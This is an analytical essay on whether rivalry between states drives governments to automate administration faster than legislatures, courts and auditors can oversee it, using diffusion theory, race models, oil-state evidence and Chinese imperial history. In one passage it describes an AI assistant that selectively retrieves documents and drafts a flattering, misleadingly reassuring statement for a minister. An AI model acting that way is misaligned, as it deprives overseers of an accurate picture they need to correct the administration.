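# Interstate competition and democratic control over automated government administration

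## The question, and the four claims behind it

Automated administration is government work, such as assessing taxes, deciding benefits or drafting rules, that software does wholly or largely on its own. Governments have run some of their offices this way for decades, but AI that can handle a whole case is newer. Governments now have a new reason to hurry, because other states are adopting this AI and a state that keeps its human officials may fall behind. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has a programme for moving government work to AI agents. Interstate competition is rivalry between states, or the threat of it, for military, economic or diplomatic advantage. The question is whether this competition will push governments to automate faster than legislatures, courts, auditors and voters can oversee the result.

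In an invented case, a tax agency's examiners take three months to decide each company's claim for research credits. A rival government across the border gives the same job to an AI system that pays out in a day, and companies start to mention this when they choose where to build a laboratory. The finance minister tells the agency to match that speed. The agency adopts its own AI system and within a year has let most of its examiners go. Then its system begins to refuse small companies that the statute entitles to the money. The first appeal reaches a tribunal eight months later, and the national auditor arrives the year after. When parliament orders a return to human examiners, the agency has hardly any left.

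This story is plausible, but it isn't evidence, and any step in it could fail. The rival's system might save nothing after accounting for its errors, or companies might not care much how fast a credit arrives. The tribunal might catch the fault in a week, or the old examiners might be happy to come back.

### What administration is, and what software does in it

After a legislature passes a law on disability benefits, someone still has to decide whether a particular applicant with a back injury qualifies. Administration is the work of applying general rules to particular people, collecting money, keeping records, and writing the detailed regulations that statutes leave open. Ministers and judges cannot supervise every administrative act. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) explains that democracies therefore delegate this work and rely on rules, documents, review and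 appeals to make what officials do visible and open to challenge.

Which software takes over the work matters a good deal. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems by what they allow officials, auditors and citizens to do. Software at one end of the typology applies fixed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Florida, Texas and California have used such systems to decide who is eligible for public benefits, and the systems' failures typically happened because someone had coded a rule wrongly. An auditor can find that kind of error in the code, though not always easily, because thousands of rules may interact. A rule can also be easy to read and still do harm. For example, a rule that refuses anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment may exclude women who took maternity leave.

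Other systems learn their rules from past records and produce a score or advice. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a statistical formula whose weights an auditor can read. Nobody can usefully interpret the weights of a deep neural network, so auditors have to run cases through the system and examine the results. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are harder still to audit because an outside company usually trained the model and the agency never saw how. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to help business owners with regulations, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

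Agentic AI systems plan and carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. A person sets the goal and the limits, and the software works out the steps, consults databases and acts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) paper *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term for several coordinated agents and calls a single one an "AI agent", but the distinction matters little for oversight because the software acts in either case. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, as an agentic system and hopes that it will one day coordinate the agents of different agencies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the characteristic failure, in which an agent raises a debt or cancels a licence on grounds the statute does not support, and nobody can identify an officer who made the decision. Agents act too quickly and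 too often for an official to review each act beforehand. Overseers would have to watch the system while it runs and be able to step in, which is a different job from checking finished decisions.

These differences limit what any one case can prove. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government and found that 31% cited one kind of system as motivation but studied another, while 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. A scandal over badly coded benefit rules is good evidence about slow correction but weaker evidence about agents.

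### How a democracy controls its administration, and how it might stop

Democratic control is the ability of citizens and their representatives to direct, inspect, correct and stop what the administration does. Elections and legislation set the direction. Budgets give legislatures a blunter tool, since an agency without money has to stop. Courts and appeal bodies can reverse a decision about one person, and sometimes strike down the practice behind it. Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders inspect government records. Auditors look for problems whether or not anyone has complained, which political scientists call "police patrol" oversight. In "fire alarm" oversight, by contrast, a legislature waits for affected people, journalists or interest groups to report a problem. This takes much less work, but it depends on someone noticing the problem.

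Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, shows how long it can take to notice problems. It uses AI to evaluate requests for approval of certain treatments before patients receive them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for information about the scheme in March 2026. In September, six months after suing, it published records of delayed and denied care and reports of harm to patients. It released more than 800 further pages in October, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026) report in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The foundation campaigns for tighter limits on such systems, so its reading of the records is an advocate's. Agents could further slow channels such as appeals and information requests, because citizens can use agents too. Rystrøm and colleagues expect software that files requests on people's behalf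 to raise demand on public services sharply, and there's no obvious reason why these channels would be exempt.

Officials themselves are a channel of democratic control. In July 2026 Nikki Budzinski, a member of the US Congress, said that staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs had reported claims-processing technology producing incorrect information, according to Robles (2026) in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. Congress heard of the problem because people still worked on the claims. Officials can also refuse orders. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, quoted in a Lawfare article, regards the "threat of criminal sanction for subordinates" as a very powerful check on the executive, but nobody can threaten software with prison. *Law-Following AI* warns that government agents may obey unlawful orders much more readily than human employees would, unless their designers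 build them to follow the law. An agent that reliably refused illegal orders would partly replace the official who refused them.

Discussions of AI in government often conflate two different ways to lose control. One is the oversight gap, the delay between when an administrative system starts doing something and when overseers can check and correct it. In the invented case, the gap was eight months for the tribunal and longer for the auditor. Everyone involved still had the legal power to act, but they were late.

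The other is the loss of citizen leverage, the influence people have because the state needs something they can withhold, such as taxes, labour or military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this need has done as much as elections, perhaps more, to keep states responsive to their people, and builds on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's account of how rulers' dependence on their subjects shaped the state. It contrasts these states with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their people. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's output, the government could fund itself by taxing that output. Citizens would then have less to bargain with, and elections might continue as before but decide less and less.

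More auditors and faster courts could close an oversight gap, but they would do nothing for citizens' leverage, since a government that doesn't need its citizens can ignore even an excellent audit report. An oversight gap can open this year in a single office, whereas leverage through taxes would last until AI had displaced a large part of all paid work. Automating the benefits office hardly affects that leverage. The two problems overlap only in the official who can refuse orders. A government that no longer needs officials' labour has removed both an overseer and a source of leverage.

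### When a rival is really the cause

Governments often copy each other, mostly without being forced to. Political scientists call the spread of a practice from state to state diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) set out four routes for it in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on how markets and democracy spread. The tax agency could have spread by any of them.

- **Competition.** The neighbour's one-day refunds draw laboratories across the border, and the agency automates to get them back.
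- **Coercion.** A more powerful state, or a lender it influences, makes automation a condition of a trade deal or a loan.
- **Learning.** Officials read the neighbour's results, conclude that the system works, and want one.
- **Emulation** (or imitation). Governments they admire have such systems, and having one has become part of looking like a modern state.

Under competition and coercion, other states' choices change a government's payoffs. An agency that doesn't change loses laboratories under competition, or a loan under coercion. Under learning, a neighbour's choice only provides information, and under emulation it only sets a fashion. A government that ignores either may miss a good idea, but no rival penalises it for refusing, so only competition and coercion amount to pressure from rivals. A minister who says "other countries are doing this" may be describing any of the four mechanisms.

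Another possibility is that governments automate for reasons unrelated to other countries. Simmons and colleagues treat independent national choice as the null hypothesis, the explanation a researcher has to rule out first, and it is a strong explanation for automated administration. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources, according to Will's report, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). Rojas did mention China and Russia, but as a reason to regulate AI. American states are also buying AI to check food-aid cases, under coercive pressure from Washington rather than from a foreign rival. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, traces the push to a federal law that will make most states with payment error rates of 6% or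 more pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost of benefits. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year.

Researchers can separate the routes, with effort. To show competition, they have to link a government's decision to earlier decisions by the particular states it competes with, not just to its general exposure to the world economy. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied antismoking policies in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found all four routes at work. The boundaries between the categories are not always clear, and Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, call them a patchy set, though a widely accepted one. Perhaps the closest precedent for automation is the cutting of public-sector jobs by rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s, which Chang Kil Lee and David Strang studied in the same collection that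 sets out the four routes. They found no sign of coercion and did not think competition was the main driver. Governments had learned from each other, but selectively. They took seriously the evidence that cuts worked and discounted the evidence that they didn't. If AI spreads through governments in the same way, it could spread quickly and unwisely even without pressure from rival states.

### The four claims

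The argument that rivalry between states endangers democratic control depends on four claims: AI administration gives a state an advantage, rivals' adoption forces others to follow, adoption moves faster than oversight, and lost control is hard to recover.

The **advantage claim** is that automating administration gives a state an edge over other states, beyond greater efficiency at home. Buying weapons faster might give it such an edge, but issuing dog licences faster would not. The claim would be weaker if governments that automated did no better than similar governments that held back, once errors, appeals and repayments were counted. It would also be weaker if the savings were real but made no difference to revenue, investment or military strength. In 2025 the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* judged that AI had not yet made a transformative impact in government, but systems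 have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement is a starting point at best.

The **pressure claim** can hold even if automation brings no real advantage. Simmons and colleagues point out that, in competition for investors, it is enough for people to believe that a policy makes a country more attractive. But rivalry isn't forcing governments to automate if they do so when budgets shrink or staff leave, regardless of what their rivals have done, or if those that decline neither suffer a loss nor fear one. The model used by Simmons and colleagues also assumes that effects arrive fairly soon and that governments can see who is competing with whom. Both assumptions seem less plausible for military and diplomatic rivalry than for competition over tax rates.

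The **oversight claim** would be weakened if the gap shrank as automation grew. This could happen, because software can log every decision, and an auditor with good tools might check a whole caseload instead of a sample. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* lists accountability among the three main opportunities of AI in government, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes fuller records of how agencies reach decisions, with continuing audits, so that AI would strengthen review. But the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) reports a shared view among officials that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. These officials are well placed to judge, but they don't provide a measurement of the gap. Even if the gap is widening, rivalry could be blamed only if the gap is wider where rivalry is stronger.

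The **recovery claim** would fail if governments regularly switched off bad systems, repaid people and rebuilt their staff within, say, one electoral term. In Peterson's formal model, temporary pressure to modernise leaves later democratic governments with automated procedures that they struggle to unwind. This lock-in follows from the model's assumptions, and evidence from real agencies is needed to tell whether they meet those assumptions.

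Some of these claims could be true and others false. If the pressure claim were false and the last two were true, democratic control would still be in danger. But an international agreement to slow down would be the wrong remedy, because the causes (tight budgets, lost staff, ministers in a hurry) would all be domestic.

No single kind of evidence can settle this, mainly because no state has yet run most of its administration on agents for long enough to study. Theorists can work out the conditions under which rivalry would leave a government no choice, but not how often those conditions hold. Historians can study how centuries of military rivalry affected taxation, bureaucracy and political rights, but the administrators in those centuries were people. Experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually measure what individuals think over a short time. In the preregistered experiment in *Artificial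 Intelligence in Government* (2025), people valued the benefits of government AI but felt that they had less democratic control, which may or may not reflect an actual loss of control. Governments' current use of automated systems is the most direct evidence available, but much of it involves hand-coded rules and scoring models rather than agents, and few of the officials who chose these systems recorded whether they had a rival state in mind.

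## Theory: why rivalry might force governments to automate

No authority protects states from each other, so a government has reason to care about its country's strength relative to its rivals, as well as whether its own people are better off than last year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this old idea from international relations to AI and suggests that the ability to automate labour could become the source of economic competitiveness. *Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that geopolitical pressure will push states to automate. If automation lets a rival's tax office collect more revenue with half the staff, the rival has money and people to spare for something else, such as its army.

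A government rarely knows how large its rival's advantage is. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but AI is much harder to measure, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that assessments of AI capabilities are often wrong. Two governments can therefore disagree about which of them is ahead, and a nervous one may rush to catch up with a rival that isn't racing. The paper is about the race to build AI that far exceeds human intelligence. It says China does not yet appear committed to that race, although many Americans speak as if it had begun.

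The last step in the argument is that review takes time. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay by Enow from Oxford's school of government, connects this order to a wider worry about a "democracy speed gap". An authoritarian government can put a system into use without parliamentary debate, public consultation or judicial review, whereas a democratic one may need months or years to complete them. A minister who thinks this way will regard a six-week pilot as six weeks lost to the rival, regardless of any faults it finds.

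This step doesn't necessarily follow from the others, because governments can also speed up a review by hiring more reviewers or by setting standard requirements in advance, as the European Union's AI Act does for different categories of risk.

### Competition as a force on institutions

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, has a general theory that military and economic competition pushes societies to adopt new technology. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he agreed with critics of the idea that technology drives history that it "merely opens the door", but added that this competition "forces us through". Any society can ignore an invention while its neighbours ignore it too. Once one of them uses it to become richer or stronger, the others have to copy it or gradually lose resources to that neighbour. This process is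 called selection, in which states whose institutions do worse in competition decline or disappear.

Actual defeats can be rare because leaders try to foresee them. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another. Unlike the airflow in a wind tunnel, though, the threat that frightens a cabinet may not be real. Dafoe admits that this makes the theory hard to test. A historian may find ministers talking about national greatness in the cabinet's papers, but can't easily tell whether they learned to talk that way because of competition.

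Dafoe's main example is Japan, where the pressure is unusually easy to see. The Tokugawa regime gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and by Dafoe's account Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Japan had been free to choose only until a stronger power challenged it, and its isolation by sea had long delayed that challenge.

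British electricity is a closer parallel to administration, because local democratic control was at stake. Dafoe takes this case from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain long relied on local power plants, which Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy because localities ran them. The First World War made the cost of this fragmented supply hard to ignore, and in 1926 Parliament passed a law to create a national grid, which was running by the mid-1930s. Dafoe puts the change too late, in the Second World War. Britain gave up local control because it had become too expensive, not because the country had been conquered.

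The theory explains patterns across many societies and long periods better than it explains one ministry's decision, where personalities and ideas matter more. It applies less to a country that is hard to attack. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although people can still push reforms through by claiming that their country is losing its strategic position. If Japan could hold out for two centuries, the theory may be right about where competition leads but still be a poor guide to the next ten years.

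Falling costs could produce the same pattern without interstate rivalry. Rulers usually want more revenue and control whether or not a neighbour threatens them, and better transport and communications made it cheaper to govern distant provinces directly. AI may also make casework cheaper.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested a related idea on two centuries of data. They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries. Countries adopted them faster in periods when power was less concentrated in a few states. Milner and Solstad argue that new technology nearly always has opponents at home, and leaders overrule them only when falling behind looks more dangerous than fighting them. This is good support for the pressure claim in general, but adopting a technology like the tractor is different from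 automating a tax office. The study also explains worldwide waves of adoption, so it can't show that a threatened country adopts faster than a safe one.

Milner and Solstad's list of opponents of new technology includes industries protecting their profits, consumers worried about safety, voters worried about who will lose out, and workers worried about their jobs. The barriers to adoption include safety standards and legal action. This opposition matters for democratic control in a benefits office, more obviously than it does for a railway, because complaints and lawsuits are how a democracy finds out that something has gone wrong there.

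### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

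Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The n teams are then in the same position, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing raises its payoff by s × e, so the higher chance of winning adds εse/µ to its expected payoff. But the cut also makes winning riskier, and since the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, this lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, they keep complete safety.

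With µ = 1 and two teams at full enmity, each chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. A larger µ also lowers the risk, because capability then mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. For two teams at full enmity with µ = 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to one third when each team knows only its own capability, and to five twelfths when each knows both. A team takes more risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close behind.

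Government administration differs from the race, which ends when one team wins and in which only the winner's precautions matter. No state can end the competition by administering benefits better than its rivals, and every state that installs a bad system has to bear the consequences. This should make governments less willing to take risks. Enmity and the reward for skimping on precautions still matter, though, and a simpler game can show how.

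### Two states and one review

In this invented game, two states are about to automate their tax offices, and each must decide whether to review the system first. If both review, each ends up with 10. If only one skips the review, it takes 4 from its rival, but it also has an expected loss, c, from the wrong decisions, appeals and repairs that a review would have prevented. If both skip it, neither gains from the other, and each has the expected loss c.

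| | B reviews | B skips review |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 6, B: 14 − c |
| A skips review | A: 14 − c, B: 6 | A: 10 − c, B: 10 − c |

If B reviews, A gets 10 by reviewing and 14 − c by skipping. If B skips, A gets 6 by reviewing and 10 − c by skipping. Either way, A does better by skipping if c is below 4 and by reviewing if c is above 4. A therefore doesn't need to predict what B will do, and the same is true for B.

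With c = 2, both states skip the review and end at 8, although they could have had 10 each. With c = 6, both review and keep their 10. The states do worse with the more reliable technology because, when a system seldom fails, they skip a review that was still worth having.

Suppose c is still 6, but the rulers feel only half of it. The other half falls on people whose claims the system wrongly refuses and who can't hold a minister accountable. The rulers decide as if c were 3, so both skip review. They believe their states end at 7, but each ends at 4. The technology and the rivalry are the same as in the version where both states reviewed and kept 10.

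Weak accountability is therefore part of what drives the race, and the race may weaken it further. Rulers who feel a share a of the loss c from failures skip review whenever a × c is less than 4, so when c = 6 they review only if they feel more than two thirds of the loss. Courts that award compensation, auditors who publish their findings and voters who hear about failures all raise that share. If automation weakens these checks, rulers feel less of the next failure and have more reason to skip the next review. A state with strong checks can keep reviewing even when its rival skips, because if its rulers feel the whole loss when c = 6, the state's payoff is 6 if it reviews and 4 if it doesn't.

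The result depends just as much on the 4 that a state gains by going first. If a quick review gives up a lead worth only 1, rulers will carry it out even if they feel only half of c = 6. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect military strength broadly but with a delay. If AI follows that pattern, a state loses very little by spending a month on review. But AI could spread through governments much faster than electricity spread through armies. Rulers could also misjudge the value of the lead and never find out, because when both states skip review, each ends at 10 − c whatever the lead was worth.

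Real states also face each other more than once. With c = 2, a state that stops reviewing while its rival continues gains 2 in the first year, getting 12 instead of 10. If the rival responds by never reviewing again, the state loses 2 in every later year. Both therefore have reason to keep reviewing if they value each year at least half as much as the one before. But each must be able to see whether the other is reviewing, and a foreign tax office's internal checks are harder to observe than a missile silo. More information about a rival's precautions would help here, whereas more information about who is ahead makes the race between AI developers worse.

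The outcome of the game depends on c and the value of the lead, and it flips when c crosses 4, but nobody has measured either quantity for a real ministry. The game also leaves out choices that real rulers have, such as to stop competing, as some rulers do in Gennaioli and Voth's model of war and taxation in early modern Europe.

The game can also arise without a foreign rival. Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* describes an arms race between agencies and their own citizens. People use AI to write more and longer comments on proposed rules, and agencies turn to AI to read them. The pressure on those agencies would be just as strong if every other country banned AI. By one 2025 estimate, people already used AI to help write a fifth of public submissions to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

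### Whether an automated bureaucracy makes a state stronger

Both models assume that going first brings an advantage. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, tries to explain where that advantage would come from. McBride, an adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that works with governments, believes that debates about AI and national power focus on chips, energy and talent and neglect bureaucracy. A state with capable, AI-enabled offices could carry out huge projects, such as doubling its energy generation, and could manage an economy that AI had disrupted. Better and faster decisions would also help its defence.

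It could also export its systems, and its standards with them. China has sold smart-city technology around the world, and many developing countries have adopted digital government systems that build on India's. In one of McBride's scenarios, the United States and Europe invest too little and China builds the infrastructure for most of the world's digital governments.

McBride offers history and examples but no test, and some of the examples fit the argument badly. The United States leads in AI but, by McBride's account, has no clear vision of an AI-enabled bureaucracy. Estonia and Denmark top the international rankings for digital government, yet the European Union depends on American technology. These cases would be surprising if good digital administration quickly made states powerful. McBride could fairly answer that the advantage will come later, but the claim would then rest on a forecast.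 Exports look like the strongest part of the case, since a country that keeps its records on a foreign system may find it hard to leave. But that helps the few states that sell such systems, and most states will be buying them.

### Reasons to doubt that governments must hurry

States rarely disappear today. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition of other countries restored Kuwait's independence within months. A government that runs its benefits office slowly for a decade may lose some investors and skilled workers, but it will almost certainly survive, so it can weigh those losses against the value of careful review. Taiwan has stronger reasons to automate quickly than New Zealand does, but even in Taiwan those reasons apply more to air defence than to pensions. Competition could still select against slower governments through gradual decline, but they would have time to audit automated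 systems.

Bad automation also weakens the state that adopts it. Enow gives the example of China's COVID-tracking apps, whose false positives trapped millions of people in lockdowns, and argues that such failures compound when nobody can effectively challenge them. In the two-state game, this means that c is large, so a government that understood its own interests would review, but governments don't always understand their interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a long history of armed forces trusting digital data to save time, labour and lives, and equally long evidence that this trust is dangerous. A finance ministry can make the same mistake with other people's tax credits, since soldiers can make it even when their own side's lives depend on the data.

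Some advocates of government AI have the opposite worry, that democracies are adopting it too slowly and will have to rush later. An agency that starts early has time to hire people who understand the systems, test them, build safeguards and learn from small mistakes. If it waits, it misses this preparation while the pressure to automate grows. Then a conspicuous failure or a new political priority creates a crisis, and the agency skimps on testing and security. By then the systems are more powerful, and the agency may have fewer suppliers to choose from and less bargaining power with them.

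In the game, a crisis raises the value of going first. If the lead rises from 4 to 8, both states skip review even when their rulers feel the full c = 6, and each ends at 4. A state whose earlier experience had lowered c to 3 would end at 7. But a lower c also makes skipping more tempting in calm times, when the lead is worth only 4. Early adoption can therefore make a government want more automation than it can safely handle.

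The argument for starting early does not justify dropping the pilot, because the agency gains its experience from testing. The argument also depends on the agency keeping the people who learned from the tests. A tax office that automates early and lets its examiners go may be no better prepared for a crisis than one that waited.

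## Theory: how automation could weaken democratic control

A government that has automated most of its offices, whether to keep up with a rival or to save money, may depend less on its citizens. Its ministers may also know less about what those offices do.

### What a state needs from its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes the control people exercise deliberately, by voting, protesting or suing, from the leverage they have because the state needs them. This leverage can work without anyone meaning to use it. A finance minister who wants more revenue has a reason to fund schools even if no voter asks for them, since educated workers earn more and pay more tax. The paper argues that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later.

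A government that relied on taxes from AI's output would gain less from keeping its people educated and productive. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives. Automated forces would remove that risk, and AI surveillance might find the organisers of a protest before it began. Politicians might also ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, and citizens might eventually need their own AI just to follow the law.

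Democratic control could weaken without a coup or an AI that disobeys. In the paper's milder scenario, crime and petty corruption fall, services improve, and people keep voting. But the government has less to lose by ignoring them, because it no longer risks a strike, a tax revolt or a mutiny.

The argument has three steps, with uneven support. The first is that rulers granted rights when they needed taxpayers and soldiers, which historians can check. The second, that AI will replace most of what people supply, is a projection, and most governments still depend heavily on taxing their people. The third is that a state that doesn't need its people will stop serving them. No state has ever been in that position, so the paper uses the closest comparison, a state funded mainly by oil.

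### What oil states show

A ruler with enough oil money can keep taxes low and pay off the people whose support matters, such as army officers. Everyone else then has less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money. If rentier states work this way, oil should make democracy rarer.

Political scientists disagree about whether dependence on oil and minerals weakens democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) found that it neither undermined democracy nor made transitions to democracy less complete. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries with each other, but Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo instead looked at how each country changed as its dependence on resources changed. In the published version (2011), they call unmeasured, lasting differences between countries the most serious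 source of bias in the earlier work.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data, which went back to 1800, and concluded that each side was partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the late 1960s a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and the profits began to reach rulers. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of states with oil income of at least $100 per person. With the threshold at $500, they did so at five times the rate.

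Haber and Menaldo had also examined 53 states that relied on natural resources and judged that 45 had suffered no political harm, since most of the 53 had become more democratic. Andersen and Ross replied that this proves little without a comparison group. Countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy over the same period.

Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power once they receive the income directly, but it doesn't always produce autocracy. This supports only part of the comparison with AI, because Andersen and Ross tested whether autocracies become democracies, whereas the worry about AI is that established democracies will decay. Canada and the United States have been significant oil producers since at least 1960 and remained democracies, although neither government has lived mainly on oil.

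The change in the 1970s matters for AI too, because AI income can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government can collect it. A country that rents its AI from foreign companies would resemble an oil exporter in 1960, with the profits going abroad and the government still taxing its people. Even the companies' home government might only swap dependence on its citizens for dependence on a few firms, which can threaten to leave, whereas an oil field can't be moved. In another respect, the comparison understates the danger. A ruler with oil money still needs clerks and police officers to obey, but a ruler with enough AI might not, because AI could do their jobs.

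### Who decides what the minister reads

Automation could weaken control over administration long before citizens lose their leverage as taxpayers, by changing who handles cases and who prepares documents. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. They expect it to make what scholars call system-level bureaucracy more common, in which central software settles cases and few or no officials deal with the public.

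An official who handles a case in person can notice that a form came late because the applicant was in hospital. This room for judgement, called discretion, makes bad rules easier to live with. In 2022 Tesla recalled driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Traffic officers can ignore a harmless rolling stop, but an automated system could punish every one. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit in such strict enforcement, because it would show legislatures which laws need rewriting. They also expect capable AI to treat unusual cases better than the simple software that agencies use now. They worry more about centralisation, because when thousands of officials no longer interpret a rule, the few people who control the software decide what it means for everyone.

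Ministers and legislators face a different problem, because they see only a small part of what their agencies know. Niu (2026) uses three episodes from imperial China to argue, in *The Chancellor Trap*, that a ruler can keep the right to make decisions while power passes to whoever prepares the papers for those decisions.

- **Qin.** The chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some stayed silent, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that, officials were too frightened to contradict him.
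- **Tang.** After a major rebellion, emperors wanted orders to reach their commanders faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to pass on some reports first and delay others. In the end their office was more powerful than the chancellor's.
- **Ming.** In 1380 the emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself. No emperor could answer all the paperwork alone, so secretaries attached a draft reply to each document. Approving a draft took a stroke of red ink, while rejecting it meant working out another answer. According to the dynasty's official history, emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

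An AI assistant can combine all of this. It selects documents, drafts the reply, and may agree too readily with its reader, because developers train such models partly on people's ratings and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose the finance minister in the earlier invented case asks whether the new tax-credit system is working. The assistant retrieves twenty documents out of several thousand and misses the small companies' complaints, because they are worded very differently from the minister's question. It then drafts a misleadingly reassuring statement to parliament, though every sentence in it may be true.

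The Chinese cases show that rulers can lose control of information without losing their titles. But Niu picked them to illustrate the mechanism, and the emperors had no opposition party or free press to tell them what the secretaries had left out. A modern minister can learn about the complaints from a newspaper. This protection would be weaker if journalists and opposition members relied on the same AI to search the same files.

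Niu also looked for modern evidence of the problem in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. After a country's score on an index of online public services rose, a public database of AI failures was less likely to record any failure there the following year. A rise of a tenth of the index's full range was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in that probability. The main estimate rests on 80 observations and isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. A second method gives a significant result but uses only six countries. Niu accepts that the data can't show whether better digital administration hides failures or prevents them. The database also covers AI failures outside government. The claim that AI summaries will cut ministers off from what their agencies know is therefore still mostly an extrapolation from history.

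### A state too strong or too weak

The danger discussed so far is a government that no longer has to listen to its citizens. Bullock and colleagues add the opposite danger, a government that can no longer govern. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives only while the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services and society is strong enough to restrain it. Outside this corridor, the state is either despotic or too weak to protect anyone's rights.

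AI could make a state either too powerful or too weak for democratic control. A government that could watch everyone and enforce every rule might become despotic. But if companies, criminals and ordinary citizens adopt AI faster than officials do, they could hide money in structures that no investigator can untangle, or generate more activity than the state can follow. A tax agency that refuses AI to protect democratic control might then be unable to tax the companies that use it, and voters have little control through a government that can't enforce its laws.

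The theory is useful as a warning against treating slow adoption as safe, but less useful as a forecast. Nobody can say where the edges of the corridor are or which edge a particular country is nearer, so almost any outcome would fit the theory afterwards.

### Whether democracy would still help a state compete

If competition between states selects for successful institutions, the spread of democracy suggests that being democratic gave states some advantage. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on what that advantage was and asks whether AI would remove it.

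The evidence is best for economic growth. One study that von Knebel cites found that income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes a democracy. Whether democracies also innovate more is disputed. They have won a disproportionate share of their wars, perhaps because leaders who fear losing the next election choose their wars more carefully. They also seem to process information better than centralised autocracies. Soviet planners, for example, could not handle the amount of information needed to run an economy from the centre.

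AI might weaken each of these democratic advantages. If AI systems do most research, a free society's inventors matter less. Automated weapons don't depend on the loyalty of soldiers. An autocrat could use AI to process the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. Von Knebel thinks democracy's advantage in information is the one most likely to vanish.

The deer at the Qin court is a reason to doubt this, because the emperor could see the animal but his officials were afraid to describe it truthfully. Faster processing doesn't help an autocrat whose subordinates report false figures, though sensors and automated records might replace some of those subordinates. Democracies may also remain careful in choosing wars, because that care comes from leaders' fear of voters, which AI wouldn't remove while elections still decided who governed.

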